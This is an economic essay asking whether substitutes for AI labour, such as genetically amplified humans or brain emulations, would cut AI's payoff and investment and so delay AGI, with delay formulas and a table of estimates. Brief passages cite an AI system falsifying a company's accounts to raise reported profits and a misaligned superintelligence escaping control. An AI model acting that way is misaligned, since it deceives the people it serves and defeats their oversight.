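# Would Making AI Less Useful Slow Its Development, and Would That Make It Safer?

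## The claim and the steps it depends on

Companies spend heavily on artificial intelligence (AI) because they expect to sell what it can do. Some writers who fear the consequences of very capable AI therefore argue that if people had another good way to get what they want from AI, they would have less reason to pay for it, so it would arrive later and be safer. The alternative might be people much more intelligent than almost anyone alive today, computer programs that reproduce the working of a particular human brain, or software too narrow in its abilities to do much harm. Each of these would be what economists call a substitute for AI labour, because it does work that AI would otherwise do, and a buyer who has it will pay less for AI.

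Suppose a firm pays an excellent analyst $60,000 a year. A company selling an AI system that does the same work can charge up to about $60,000, and if the system costs $20,000 a year to run, the seller keeps as much as $40,000. If equally good analysts then become plentiful and the salary falls to $30,000, the seller can keep at most $10,000, so halving the salary cuts the seller's earnings by three quarters. The payoff to AI is what developers and investors expect to earn in this way from a more capable system, after the cost of running it. Investors will look at that number when deciding whether to finance the next system.

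These writers worry mostly about AI that does not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. A program that only reads X-rays is not AGI, but one that could also keep the hospital's accounts and draft its contracts, learning each job much as a new employee does, would come close. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses "superintelligence" for a step beyond AGI, meaning AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific research and dealing with people. Timelines are the dates when people expect such systems to arrive, so someone who expects AGI in 2032 has shorter timelines than someone who expects it in 2060.

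Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. If a manager asks a system to raise the company's reported profits and the system falsifies the accounts, it is misaligned, even though reported profits rose. The fear is that a system too capable for anyone to correct could have the same fault.

Deciding when to build very capable AI requires distinguishing two kinds of risk. Transition risk is the one-off risk of catastrophe when people first build or release such AI, for instance a misaligned superintelligence that escapes control. Background risk is the yearly risk of catastrophe from everything else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague, and it accumulates while the world waits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery.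 The surgery, like the transition to very capable AI, carries a one-off risk of death, while the untreated disease carries a small risk every day that adds up over time. Bostrom, who is concerned in that paper with people now alive, also counts ordinary deaths from illness and old age, about 170,000 a day, as a harm of waiting.

### The four links

With these terms the argument can be stated as a chain.

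1. A substitute lowers the payoff to AI.
2. A lower payoff lowers investment in AI research.
3. Lower investment delays AGI.
4. A later AGI is a safer one.

The conclusion depends on all four steps, but being wrong about some is worse than being wrong about others. If investors ignore a lower payoff, a substitute doesn't change when AGI arrives, and nobody is worse off. But if a later AGI is more dangerous, a substitute that succeeds in delaying it does harm.

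Very able people could raise the payoff from AI or lower it. The analyst in the office competes with the AI system, but a very able person might just as well go to work building AI, or be unusually good at getting results out of it. More people like that would make AI more valuable. Economists call a good with this effect a complement, and the same person can be a substitute for AI in one job and a complement to it in another. The effect also depends on numbers, since a thousand brilliant analysts would do little to change the price of AI if a million firms want an analyst.

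*New cause area*, a forum post from March 2026, proposes work on human intelligence amplification, meaning any method of making people substantially more intelligent than they would have been. One critic replied in the comments that developers expect AGI to be cheaper than even the smartest possible humans, easier to control, and available much sooner. The lower cost matters because the cheaper AI is to run, the smaller the share of its payoff that a given substitute can take away. In the office example, if the AI system cost only $500 a year to run, the fall in the analyst's salary would cut the seller's margin from $59,500 to $29,500, or by about half instead of three quarters.

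The claim also depends on investment falling when the expected payoff falls, which may not happen. A project that costs $1 billion and is expected to return $100 billion is still worth financing if the expected return drops to $50 billion. Some people who fund or do AI research may not be after profit at all. Governments may want AI because a rival might get it, and the same critic thought that researchers pursue AGI simply because they believe they can build it.

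Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, doubts that economic forces are as strong as this discussion tends to assume. Her best example is penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but by her account nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from it until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illness in 1930 alone. She also lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution or on ethical grounds, including nuclear energy, human cloning and the genetic modification of food. These examples support her claim that restraint is possible, but they fit less well with the argument from substitutes. If penicillin's huge payoff failed to attract investment for eleven years, investment can be rather insensitive to payoffs, and lowering the payoff to AI might change less than one would hope. Most of the technologies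 on her list also stalled because people objected to them, rather than because something else did the job as well.

Recent AI progress has used a great deal of computing, which is the reason to think that money affects when AGI arrives. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) points to scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the computation put into an AI system and what the system can do, and to companies' plans to increase that computation by orders of magnitude. If he is right, less money means fewer chips and slower progress. Money would not have this effect if AGI instead required an idea that a small team with little money could find, and it would have less effect if the necessary hardware kept improving because of demand from other customers. Grace adds that progress may have an underlying limit that rises by itself each year, for example because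 the money available for hardware grows. Pushing ahead now would then only mean slower progress later. By the same reasoning, a slowdown now could be followed by a catch-up, as developers used the capacity that had built up in the meantime (an "overhang").

On safety, Grace thinks even a year or two of delay could help a good deal. Safety research and policy work would continue, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can move fast, as it did in February 2020 when the coronavirus spread. A year of delay also provides eight billion person-years, of which only a tiny part would have to go to something useful. But she also gives reasons against delay. Safety research may work better when researchers have advanced systems to study, in which case it would be wasteful to use up a limited amount of delay early. Steady progress may also give people a more accurate idea of what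 AI can do. She knew of no decisive analysis of these points and thought most of them could support either side. In Bostrom's terms, the patient gains by postponing the operation if a more skilful surgeon is likely to turn up, and otherwise just has the disease for longer.

### Bans, restrictions and price cuts

Three other things are easy to mistake for a fall in the usefulness of AI.

One is a legal ban or pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, want nations to enforce a global prohibition on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, as Bostrom reports. Such a ban would penalize attempts to build AGI without making AGI any less valuable to whoever builds it, and someone would have to detect and punish those attempts for as long as the ban lasts. A good substitute for AI would reduce the temptation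 to build it and would need no inspectors. The two can be combined, since a ban should be easier to maintain when there is less to gain by breaking it. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses, but their task would be to guide the world safely to superintelligence, whereas the cheap analyst in the office makes AI less worth buying.

Another is a restriction on the use of existing AI. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of new releases, gives an example. Anthropic sells two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, goes only to organisations that pass a verification programme and to some enterprise customers. This limits who can do what with the model, but it delays the next one only to the extent that lost sales give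 Anthropic or its investors less reason to develop it.

The last is a fall in the price of AI. Fable 5.2 costs $8 for each million tokens (fragments of words) it reads and $40 for each million it writes, a fifth less than the $10 and $50 charged for the previous version. Buyers get the same work for less money, and a seller whose own costs have fallen may earn more in total from the extra customers. If Anthropic had cut the price because cheap human analysts were taking its business, the new prices would look the same, but the payoff would have gone down. To tell whether a substitute is at work, one therefore has to know why the price fell.

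Grace's definition of slowing down AI covers several of these. It includes a general decline in funding, a shift of people and money from riskier projects to safer ones, and a halt to some kinds of work until there is good reason to think they are safe. A halt requires someone to decide on it. Substitutes mainly affect funding, although narrow software tools might also draw effort away from general systems.

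### Profit and justification

People who build AI have material motives as well as the reasons they give in public, and a substitute for AI could weaken either without affecting the other. Cheap analysts would reduce what an AI company can earn from offices, but a cancer patient would still hope that AI will find a cure. If human scientists cured cancer, the patient's reason for wanting AGI would be gone, but the company could still sell to offices.

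The public reasons for building advanced AI are weighty. Bostrom's case for superintelligence rests on curing all diseases, reversing ageing, and protecting humanity against other threats. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on intelligence amplification, argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that abundance produced by smarter people would weaken both the motive to make AGI and the public justification for it.

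The critic under *New cause area* objected that nobody is building AGI because they fear there will be too few clever people in the coming decades. The person who replied conceded being uncertain about what drives developers, and turned to how they justify their work. A single company that is asked to stop can say that somebody else will do the work anyway. That answer doesn't work against a worldwide ban, so defenders of AI research would fall back on what AI could do for people, such as curing cancer. Smarter humans are supposed to remove this defence by offering the same benefits on a tolerable schedule and without the danger. Another commenter thought that society would be unlikely to give up AGI if it could get AGI first, even after a demonstration that it could do without it.

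The reply changes what the argument has to show, because a weaker justification works through voters and governments, by making a legal pause easier to defend, rather than by reducing anyone's revenue. The argument can therefore skip the steps about payoff and investment, but it then depends on whether people who no longer need AGI for their health or prosperity would support stopping it. Evidence about investors cannot settle that, so the political argument could still hold even if substitutes turned out not to affect investment.

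### How much time a substitute has

By late 2026 AI was improving from one season to the next. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the three largest American developers, all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin. Anthropic reported that, in its own tests, Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, and 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, when the model could use tools. Customers were also asking more of such systems. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, published in December 2026, reports that weekly requests to the company's large reasoning models, which it intends for harder and longer problems, rose 3.5-fold per active business user between 20 April and 22 November, while requests to all its models rose 1.4-fold. The sample includes only businesses that already used OpenAI's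 products, so it is weak evidence about other firms.

Some substitutes would act much more slowly than this. The best-known proposal for making people smarter is to let parents choose among genetic variants for their future children, who would then have to grow up. A commenter under *New cause area* estimated that it would take 20 to 25 years before such a person could do research, and the reply estimated 15 to 20. On those figures, a child born in 2027 would start between 2042 and 2052 if the strong form of the technology were ready now, which it is not. The post itself describes having a way out of the danger in 40 years instead of 50.

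Investors look ahead, so a substitute that has not yet reached the market could in principle still lower the expected return on AI. But a company that hopes to earn back the cost of a new model within a few years has little reason to worry about competition from smarter people who have not been born yet. Narrow software tools could compete much sooner. While the slower substitutes were being developed, something else would probably have to hold back AGI. *New cause area* accepts this, making a pause or slowdown the top priority and arguing that the world would need smarter people afterwards.

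## How a lower payoff to AI becomes a later date

Even a substitute that is already on sale can affect the date of AGI only by changing somebody's budget. For almost a century, economists have argued about how research responds to prices. Calculating the delay from a smaller budget is mostly arithmetic, and the result is a delay of a few months for a substitute that removes nearly half of AI's payoff.

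### What a buyer will pay

The example of the analyst's salary can be put as a formula for the most that a seller of AI labour can earn on one task:

margin = cost of the alternative − cost of running the AI

Suppose a person charges $50 to check a contract, and an AI system can check it with $5 worth of computing. The margin is $45. If a substitute then becomes available for $30, the margin falls by 44%, to $25.

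The payoff also depends on how many contracts firms have checked, and they will have more checked at $30 than at $50. A seller who used to check a million contracts at a margin of $45 would earn as much from 1.8 million at a margin of $25. So if the lower price raised the volume by 80%, and AI did all the work, the substitute would not reduce the seller's profit. If the substitute took half the market, the total would have to reach 3.6 million contracts for the seller to earn the same.

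However, a single seller who could have earned more by charging $30 would already have done so. The extra volume from the lower price can therefore reduce such a seller's loss but not turn it into a gain. The seller would gain only if the substitute also created new demand. Very able people might do that by starting companies with their own contracts to check, which would make them complements to AI as well as substitutes for it.

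The formula also gives only the maximum margin. If competition between AI companies has already pushed the price down to $12, a human or program offering the service for $30 takes no customers from them. Substitutes should therefore reduce the payoff most where AI companies face little competition from each other, or where investors expect that competition to end.

### How research responds

According to the theory of directed technical change, research goes to the technologies that are most profitable to develop. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces that often pull in opposite directions. The price effect draws research towards whatever is scarce, because scarce things are expensive. The market-size effect draws it towards whatever is abundant, because a tool sells better when many people can use it.

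Suppose the number of skilled analysts doubles relative to other workers. Analysis becomes cheaper, so there is less to gain from a tool that produces more of it, but there are also twice as many analysts to sell the tool to. The larger market outweighs the lower price only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1. This elasticity is the percentage by which buyers shift from one kind of work to another when the relative price changes by 1%. If it is 2, doubling the relative supply of analysts lowers their relative price by about 29%, so relative spending on analysis rises by about 41% and tools for analysts become a better business. If it is 0.5, the relative price falls by three quarters, relative spending halves, and the tools become a worse business.

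Acemoglu's MIT lectures, *Directed Technological Change* (2016), taught that the market-size effect will often be stronger than the price effect. This complicates the argument from substitutes, since AI is sometimes a tool for analysts and sometimes a replacement for them. More analysts would make AI less profitable as a replacement but could make it more profitable as a tool. Much the same general model can serve both purposes, so a developer who loses one kind of customer may go on building it for the other.

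The theory so far is about the direction of research. The argument from substitutes also needs the total amount of research to fall, and *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu 2010) addresses a question closer to that. Historians had long suspected that expensive workers lead to better machines. H. J. Habakkuk held that the United States mechanised faster than Britain in the nineteenth century because American labour was scarce. Robert Allen argued similarly that high wages made the spinning jenny worth having in eighteenth-century Britain. In France and India, where wages were lower, it saved less money and spread more slowly. Both accounts also imply that a cheap alternative, in this case labour, can hold back a technology.

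Acemoglu points out that scarce labour also means fewer workers to use new machines and less profitable firms to buy them. In most of the models that economists use to study growth, scarcity slows technology down. He then works out when the historians' claim holds. Let G(L, θ) be output, where L is the amount of labour and θ the level of technology, and let C(θ) be the cost of developing that technology. (His version also includes land, capital and other inputs, which he holds fixed.) A company that develops technology and sells it to everyone else will choose θ to make G − C as large as possible, so it stops where one more improvement would add as much to cost as to output. Differentiating that condition shows how its choice changes with the supply of labour:

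dθ/dL = G_Lθ / (C_θθ − G_θθ)

The subscripts are second derivatives. The denominator is positive because each further improvement costs more than the last one did and adds no more to output than the last one did. The sign of the expression therefore depends on G_Lθ, the effect of better technology on the marginal product of labour (what one extra worker adds to output). More labour means more innovation if better technology raises the marginal product, and less innovation if better technology lowers it, in which case Acemoglu calls the technology strongly labour saving.

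In a call centre, an extra clerk might answer 40 calls a day that would otherwise go unanswered. Software that takes most of the calls itself might reduce the clerk's contribution to 10, while software that finds each customer's records might raise it to 60. A supply of good, cheap clerks makes the first kind of software less worth developing and the second kind more worth developing.

Acemoglu takes the long rise in wages as a sign that technology has mostly made workers more valuable, though he shows that wages can rise over time even when each new machine is labour saving at the margin. He finds a tendency towards labour saving in models where machines take over tasks people used to do. AGI as usually defined fits that description well, while many of today's assistants look more like the program that finds the records. He also shows that the same shortage of workers can speed up innovation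 in one industry and slow it in another. His theorem gives the direction of the response but not its size, which has to come from measurements such as those from farm labour.

AI may also create some of its own competition. In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) model researchers who choose between automating existing tasks and inventing new ones for people to do. Automation makes it cheaper to produce things with labour, which discourages further automation and encourages the invention of new tasks. A lawyer who has lost work to the $5 program may offer to check contracts for $30, becoming a substitute for AI. But the lawyer can't live on $5 a contract, and if using machines is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, the economy in the model ends up automating every task.

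### A model of AI investment

Estimating dates requires a model of how money turns into AI capability. The research organisation Epoch AI published one as *GATE* (2025). In this model, the economy can spend money on computer chips, research into better chips and research into better software. Together these determine "effective compute", the amount of computation available, adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. As effective compute grows, AI can do more kinds of task and more copies of it can run at once. This raises economic output, part of which pays for more chips and research.

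Between a starting threshold and full automation, every tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks. If the gap between the two is a factor of 100,000, for example, each tenfold step automates a fifth of the tasks that were left at the start. Epoch AI also makes the cost of adding hardware rise steeply with the speed of the expansion, because chip factories take about two years to build. Hardware loses about 30% of its value to the economy each year through failures and obsolescence.

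The investor in *GATE* is a social planner, economists' term for an imaginary decision-maker who invests to give households the most valuable stream of consumption over time. The model has no prices, wages or competing firms, so nothing in it corresponds to the margin on a contract. The planner counts every benefit, including those a company would ignore because it couldn't charge for them. Epoch AI's closest equivalent to a lower payoff is an optional setting that makes research look less rewarding to the planner than it is, to imitate firms that capture only part of the benefit. Another option makes the planner unsure how far automation can go, which tends to reduce or postpone investment.

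Human workers are the only alternative to AI in the model. In a task that AI can do, the model adds the number of human workers to the number of "digital workers", so extra people in that task make AI less valuable. In the default setting, however, people can move freely to tasks that AI can't yet do, and the economy needs some of every task. Extra people who relieve a shortage in those tasks make the digital workers' output more useful. An influx of very able people could therefore raise the return on running AI, even if it reduced the gain from automating the jobs they moved into.

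In the model, economic incentives can change when tasks are automated but not their order. Epoch AI lists this as a limitation and notes that the model leaves out directed technical change. If analysts became cheap and nurses stayed expensive, real developers might switch to automating nursing, but the model can't represent that.

The model does support starting with an elasticity of 1 between payoff and investment. Suppose each tenfold increase in spending buys the same additional amount of automation, as each tenfold increase in effective compute does in the model. A developer who values automation at V and spends x then maximizes V × ln(x) − x by choosing x = V, so if V falls by 44%, spending does too. If the return instead grew with the square root of spending, the elasticity would be 2, and a 44% fall in V would cut the best level of spending by 69%. For the all-or-nothing project that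 costs $1 billion and is expected to return many times as much, the elasticity is zero until the payoff falls below the cost.

### From money to dates

Suppose the inputs to AI research grow by a factor g every year, and that a substitute cuts them to a fraction k of what they would have been, after which they grow as fast as before. The delay in reaching any fixed target is then:

delay in years = ln(1/k) / ln(g)

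The delay does not depend on the target, because at every moment the research is where it would otherwise have been slightly earlier. In the contract example, the elasticity is 1 and inputs grow fivefold a year. The margin has fallen from $45 to $25, so k is 25/45, or 0.56. The delay is 0.588/1.609 = 0.37 years, about 4.4 months. This number and those below illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

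Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives a growth rate of five times a year since 2020 for the computation used to train the largest language models, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Over that range, the delay is between 3.9 and 5.1 months. Spending on training has grown by about 3.5 times a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. The world's supply of computing power is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has increased by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If AGI depends on that broader supply, the same cut in spending causes a delay of 7.7 months.

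Better algorithms, the other input, let developers get the same result from less computation. If they improve efficiency threefold a year and computation grows fivefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and the delay shrinks to 2.6 months. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain vary. The studies that Epoch AI cites in *GATE* found that the computation needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months, a gain of 1.7 to 2.5 times a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate about 3.5 times in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

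The figure of 2.6 months assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same pace when funding falls. Whitfill and colleagues doubt that, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need computation. In their model, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the computation available for experiments and on how hard new ideas have become to find. A permanent cut in funding therefore also delays experiments, and their equations imply that after an adjustment period the delay returns to 4.4 months, however fast algorithms were improving. The delay would be shorter if researchers could make progress with fewer chips by thinking harder. It could be much shorter if AI systems began to improve their own algorithms without needing more computation, a possibility the model excludes.

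The table shows how many months of delay a 44% fall in the payoff causes under different assumptions about how strongly investment responds and how fast inputs grow. In every case, the cut is permanent and growth continues at its old rate.

| Elasticity of investment | Fall in investment | Inputs grow 2.5× a year | 5× a year | 15× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 44% | 7.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
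| 2 | 69% | 15.4 | 8.8 | 5.2 |

The elasticity is the least certain of these numbers, and it could be zero. The assumed fall in the payoff is also on the high side, because it requires the substitute to compete with AI in everything AI is expected to do. If the substitute competed only for work that makes up a fifth of the payoff, the total payoff would fall by 9% and the delay at fivefold growth would be about three weeks.

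A cut in spending also reduces chip purchases by a smaller proportion. If rapid expansion drives up the cost of hardware, as Epoch AI assumes, then lower spending also means a lower price per chip. If the total cost rises with the square of the number of chips bought, a 44% cut in spending would reduce purchases by only 25%. Developers would also keep the chips they already own. At recent growth rates, at least 60% of the world's AI computing power comes from chips sold in the past year, so a cut in purchases would take a year or two to have most of its effect.

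At fivefold annual growth, a one-year delay requires investment to fall by 80%. With an elasticity of 1, the margin on the contract would have to drop from $45 to $9, so a substitute would have to cost $14. For a five-year delay, the substitute could cost only about a cent and a half more than running the AI.

### Slower growth

A substitute that made investment grow more slowly would delay AGI much more. Suppose AGI needs a thousand times the inputs that developers have now. Developers would reach that level in 4.3 years if their inputs grew fivefold each year, and in 6.3 years if they grew threefold. The delay would be longer if AGI needed more inputs. If it needed a million times what developers have now, the slower growth would delay it by four years instead of two.

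This might happen if the substitute kept getting cheaper or kept moving into new kinds of work, so that the payoff to AI fell further behind its old path every year. It might also happen if developers fund each system with what they earned from the last one, since thinner margins would leave less to reinvest each time. A one-time drop in price wouldn't slow growth for long if outside investors kept supplying the money. How fast spending grows matters a great deal, because chips' improving value for money would by itself increase computation by only 49% a year, and at that rate the thousandfold increase would take about 17 years.

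Growth in computation could slow without any substitute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, reported on 18 November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computation was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Those companies have grown faster than the world's chip supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on world chip production as that share becomes large. Developers have also been training each model for longer, and Epoch AI estimates that on current trends they will reach the longest worthwhile training time, about nine months, around 2027. They could make up for that by using more chips at once. If growth slows, the same cut in investment will cause a longer delay, because computation will take longer to grow back to any given level.

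Whitfill and colleagues have tried to put dates on such a slowdown. They measure progress by a system's "time horizon", a metric developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the system can complete with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon grew exponentially, as did the computation OpenAI used for research and training. In their model the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of computation halves that of the time horizon. They apply the model to OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which computation grows more slowly from about 2028. The model then predicts that systems will be able to complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. Reaching 80% reliability on those tasks comes seven years later than the old trend implies, because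 it takes longer to achieve and so more of the progress falls in the years of slower growth.

They checked one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share algorithms but differ in training computation. On logarithmic scales, a common straight line accounted for about 91% of the variation in time horizon within each family and test, though the trend levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They don't regard this result as decisive, and it can't show whether a new kind of algorithm might raise capability faster without faster growth in computation.

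Something like that may have happened since 2024. Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. Yet Epoch AI gives a single growth rate for training computation since 2020, five times a year. That rate leaves out the computation used to answer questions, which is greater for reasoning models, and the index measures something different from METR's time horizon. But if one idea can more than double the pace of progress, a cut in spending could delay AGI by much less than the formula suggests, provided that the people who have the next idea can still afford to try it.

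## Smarter people and brain emulations as substitutes for AI

Two of the proposed substitutes for AI are many more very intelligent people and emulations of human brains run on computers. These new minds could do work that AI would otherwise do, but they could also help improve AI, since the next big idea in AI research will probably come from somebody very intelligent. Their effect on when AGI arrives therefore depends on which work they would do.

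### Smarter people in the market for work

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's case for intelligence amplification starts from the reasons people give for wanting AGI. They argue that human ingenuity has produced much of what people value, so AGI, being more ingenious, should bring cures for diseases, longer lives, abundant energy, cheap housing, and more art and software. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025), he answers that nobody would need to gamble on AGI for these things if millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing.

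He has in mind a large amplification of 30 to 50 IQ points. On the usual scale, with an average of 100, about 1,350 people in a million score above 145. If a million people gained 30 points, about 159,000 of them would score above 145. So even if only one child in a hundred had that gain, each new generation would contain a little more than twice as many people above 145. In the earlier example, doubling the relative supply of analysts cuts their relative pay by 29% if buyers switch easily between kinds of work, and by 75% if they don't. AI that does an analyst's job would then bring in much less money.

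The change would be slow, though, because people work for about 40 years. A decade after the first of these children took jobs, the number of workers with IQs above 145 would have risen by only about 30%. A high IQ score also isn't the same as being good at the work people want from AI.

In 2026, Benson-Tilsen guessed that the prospect of smarter people would slow AI somewhat, but that the effect was "presumably not very large". Many AI developers want money, power or status, he argued, and would find another justification for building AI if this prospect undermined their current one. He wasn't confident, because he found it hard to say how much a society's hopes for its future influence what people build. But developers who want money should be the most sensitive to competition from cheap geniuses, once there are enough geniuses to affect earnings.

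David T, who commented on *New cause area*, says developers expect AGI long before smarter people. If the developers are right, smarter people will arrive too late to affect anybody's earnings. Benson-Tilsen replies that the prospect of smarter people would make a global ban easier to defend, an argument that doesn't depend on earnings.

David T also pointed out that some people hope AGI will itself make humans smarter. Another commenter, Riccardo Zucco, suggested aligning AI first, then using it to develop intelligence amplification faster and more safely. For people who think this way, smarter humans are one more reason to want AI.

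Nobody in the exchange had evidence on whether society would give up AGI after seeing what smarter people could do. Benson-Tilsen said he was quite uncertain, and hoped somebody would find out why people pursue AGI and what would make researchers stop. He thinks about 45% of people accept genetic selection to prevent disease, but only about 30% accept it to raise intelligence. These rough figures are a problem for the political argument, because supporters of a ban might lose allies by tying it to a technology that most people don't accept. He would present the technology to the public more broadly, as a way for parents to give their children long and healthy lives.

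### Smarter people in the laboratory

Increasing the number of brilliant people would also increase the number of brilliant AI researchers. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists every reason he can think of that intelligence amplification might make AI more dangerous, including several he doesn't believe. He assumes that anyone could get the technology, since limiting it to people with good intentions would be unfair and probably impossible. The people it made smarter would then choose their work based on pay, prestige and curiosity.

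Benson-Tilsen divides AI research into a resource-heavy kind (Red) and an idea-heavy kind (Blue). Resource-heavy research applies far more computing to ideas that already work. It needs large data centres, which governments can detect by their chips, power use and heat, and at any given moment it is the research most likely to set off a runaway improvement in AI. Idea-heavy research looks for new ideas. People can do it by talking to each other and running programs on ordinary computers, so it is hard to police or even to define. Benson-Tilsen thinks idea-heavy research does more to bring AGI closer in the long run.

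Making people smarter would directly speed up AI research most where progress depends on difficult ideas. Lower earnings from AI would leave less money for data centres, but would do little to slow research that needs only a good idea and an ordinary computer. Smarter people could therefore shift AI development from data centres, which governments can monitor, to research that they can't.

Resource-heavy research would also gain some of the new talent, because it pays well and the companies doing it could recruit people directly. Warnings about AI might deter some of them, but the field keeps attracting researchers who have heard the same warnings.

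AI companies might even speed up before any of the children were old enough to work, if they feared that smarter people would overtake or stop them. A government might hurry for the same reason if it saw a rival country raising a generation of geniuses and not sharing the technology. The argument from substitutes depends on the opposite response, in which investors who see competition coming invest less. Racing makes much more sense for a developer who expects a permanent advantage from being first than for one who hopes for a few good years of sales.

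Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons to expect safety research to gain less from the extra talent than AI research in general. If it gained as much, the harm might be small. AI developers can try many ideas at once, see quickly which ones work, and combine the successes. The hardest alignment problems show up only in AGI, which nobody can experiment on yet. Researchers therefore have to understand one obstacle before they know where to look for a way round it, and adding people helps less with that kind of work. Alignment also depends more on patience, humility and judgement, which IQ tests measure poorly. It may need a few extraordinary people, while AI development can also use many who are merely clever. Regulation would also gain less than AI research, because it depends on explaining the danger to voters and officials who are already adults and would think no faster than before.

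Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, expects a more even result. Commenting on another of Benson-Tilsen's posts, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he predicts that amplified people would do better research on both alignment and AI, which would leave the world in much the same situation. But if unaligned AGI is on course to arrive before anyone solves alignment, speeding up both kinds of research equally would make the disaster come sooner. Benson-Tilsen includes this among the arguments against his own proposal.

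His case for amplification allows that some geniuses would build AI, but he hopes that intelligence would change their minds, since smarter researchers should find it easier to see that they were making something that could kill them. Less gifted colleagues might also lose their nerve if people plainly cleverer than themselves kept telling them to stop. He also applies what philosophers call a reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the danger, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best one, so more intelligence probably helps. In part 2 he concedes that this coincidence is less strange than it sounds, because laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are now, and a rapid rise in intelligence could leave those institutions unable to control a dangerous technology.

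A reader of part 2 offered some evidence on whether intelligence makes people cautious about AI. By the reader's estimates, between 1 million and 11 million people alive today have an IQ above 145, yet almost none of them are trying to do anything about the danger. Benson-Tilsen replied that his view now probably depends most on how good amplified people would be at strategy. The reader's evidence is weak, because almost nobody of average intelligence works on the problem either. It would be more useful to know whether the most intelligent AI researchers are more likely than their colleagues to quit.

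### Twenty years to grow up

Children need about 20 years before they can do research, and somebody has to develop the technology first. One commenter on part 2 guessed that strong amplification was about 50 years away, because a lightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood in good health before anybody tried larger changes. The commenter expected AGI in 5 to 20 years. Benson-Tilsen thinks $200 million to $1 billion might be enough to make the technology work within 5 to 10 years. He allows another 15 to 20 years for the children to grow up, so the first amplified researchers would start work in 20 to 30 years if someone pays for the development.

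Making adults smarter would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and Benson-Tilsen would prefer this approach if he knew how to do it. But each experiment on an adult brain could take months or years, while geneticists can already compare the genes and abilities of very large numbers of living people. In April 2026, he invited scientists to apply for a grant round in *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*. The topics ranged from cell engineering to ethics and policy, which suggests that researchers are still choosing their methods.

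He argues that the work is worth starting now even if AGI will probably come first. Suppose that AGI has the same chance h of arriving each year, that it kills everyone if it arrives before people are ready for it, and that smarter people make the world ready in year T. The chance of surviving is then (1 − h)^T. If h is 10%, getting ready in year 40 instead of year 50 adds

0.9^40 − 0.9^50 = 0.0148 − 0.0052 = 0.0096

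to the chance of survival, or about one percentage point. If h is 5%, the gain is 0.1285 − 0.0769, or about five points.

These gains are large for a small research programme, but a slow substitute can still do little if AGI is near. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, it is more likely than not to arrive within seven years, and there is only a 1.5% chance that it will not have arrived by year 40.

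The example also keeps h fixed, although a substitute is supposed to lower it. If the prospect of smarter people cut h from 10% to 9% for all 40 years, the chance of reaching year 40 would rise from 1.5% to 2.3%, which is nearly as valuable as getting ready ten years earlier. But if developers hurried for fear of being overtaken, h would go up. A rise from 10% to 12.3%, or from 5% to 6.2%, would cancel the benefit of those ten years. The children could add to AI research only after growing up, so for the first two decades any such rise would have to come from other people's expectations about them.

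### Emulations on the same hardware

A brain emulation would begin as a copy of an adult, so it would need no childhood. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written a book about a society of emulated people, or "ems", sees them as serious competitors to AI. Because computers are improving and human brains aren't, AI could in time make people uncompetitive at almost all mental work, even work better suited to human ways of thinking. An emulation would run a human mind on the same computers as AI, so which of them did better would depend on the software.

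Hanson expects emulated people to win back many jobs that humans had lost to machines, and to keep some for a long time, much as builders still use wood although they have steel. He thinks the brain's software is so well integrated that programmers would need unrealistically large investments to match it at what it does best. If he is right, the cost of using emulations instead of AI would fall along with the cost of running AI, and AI sellers' margins would shrink.

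Some supporters of emulation conclude that it would slow AI down, because there would be less reason to invest in AI for work that emulated people could already do. But emulated people would need rest and might have rights, so employers couldn't treat them quite like software. Hanson has suggested that an economy of emulated people could double every month, in which case AI could receive a smaller share of spending and still get more money than before.

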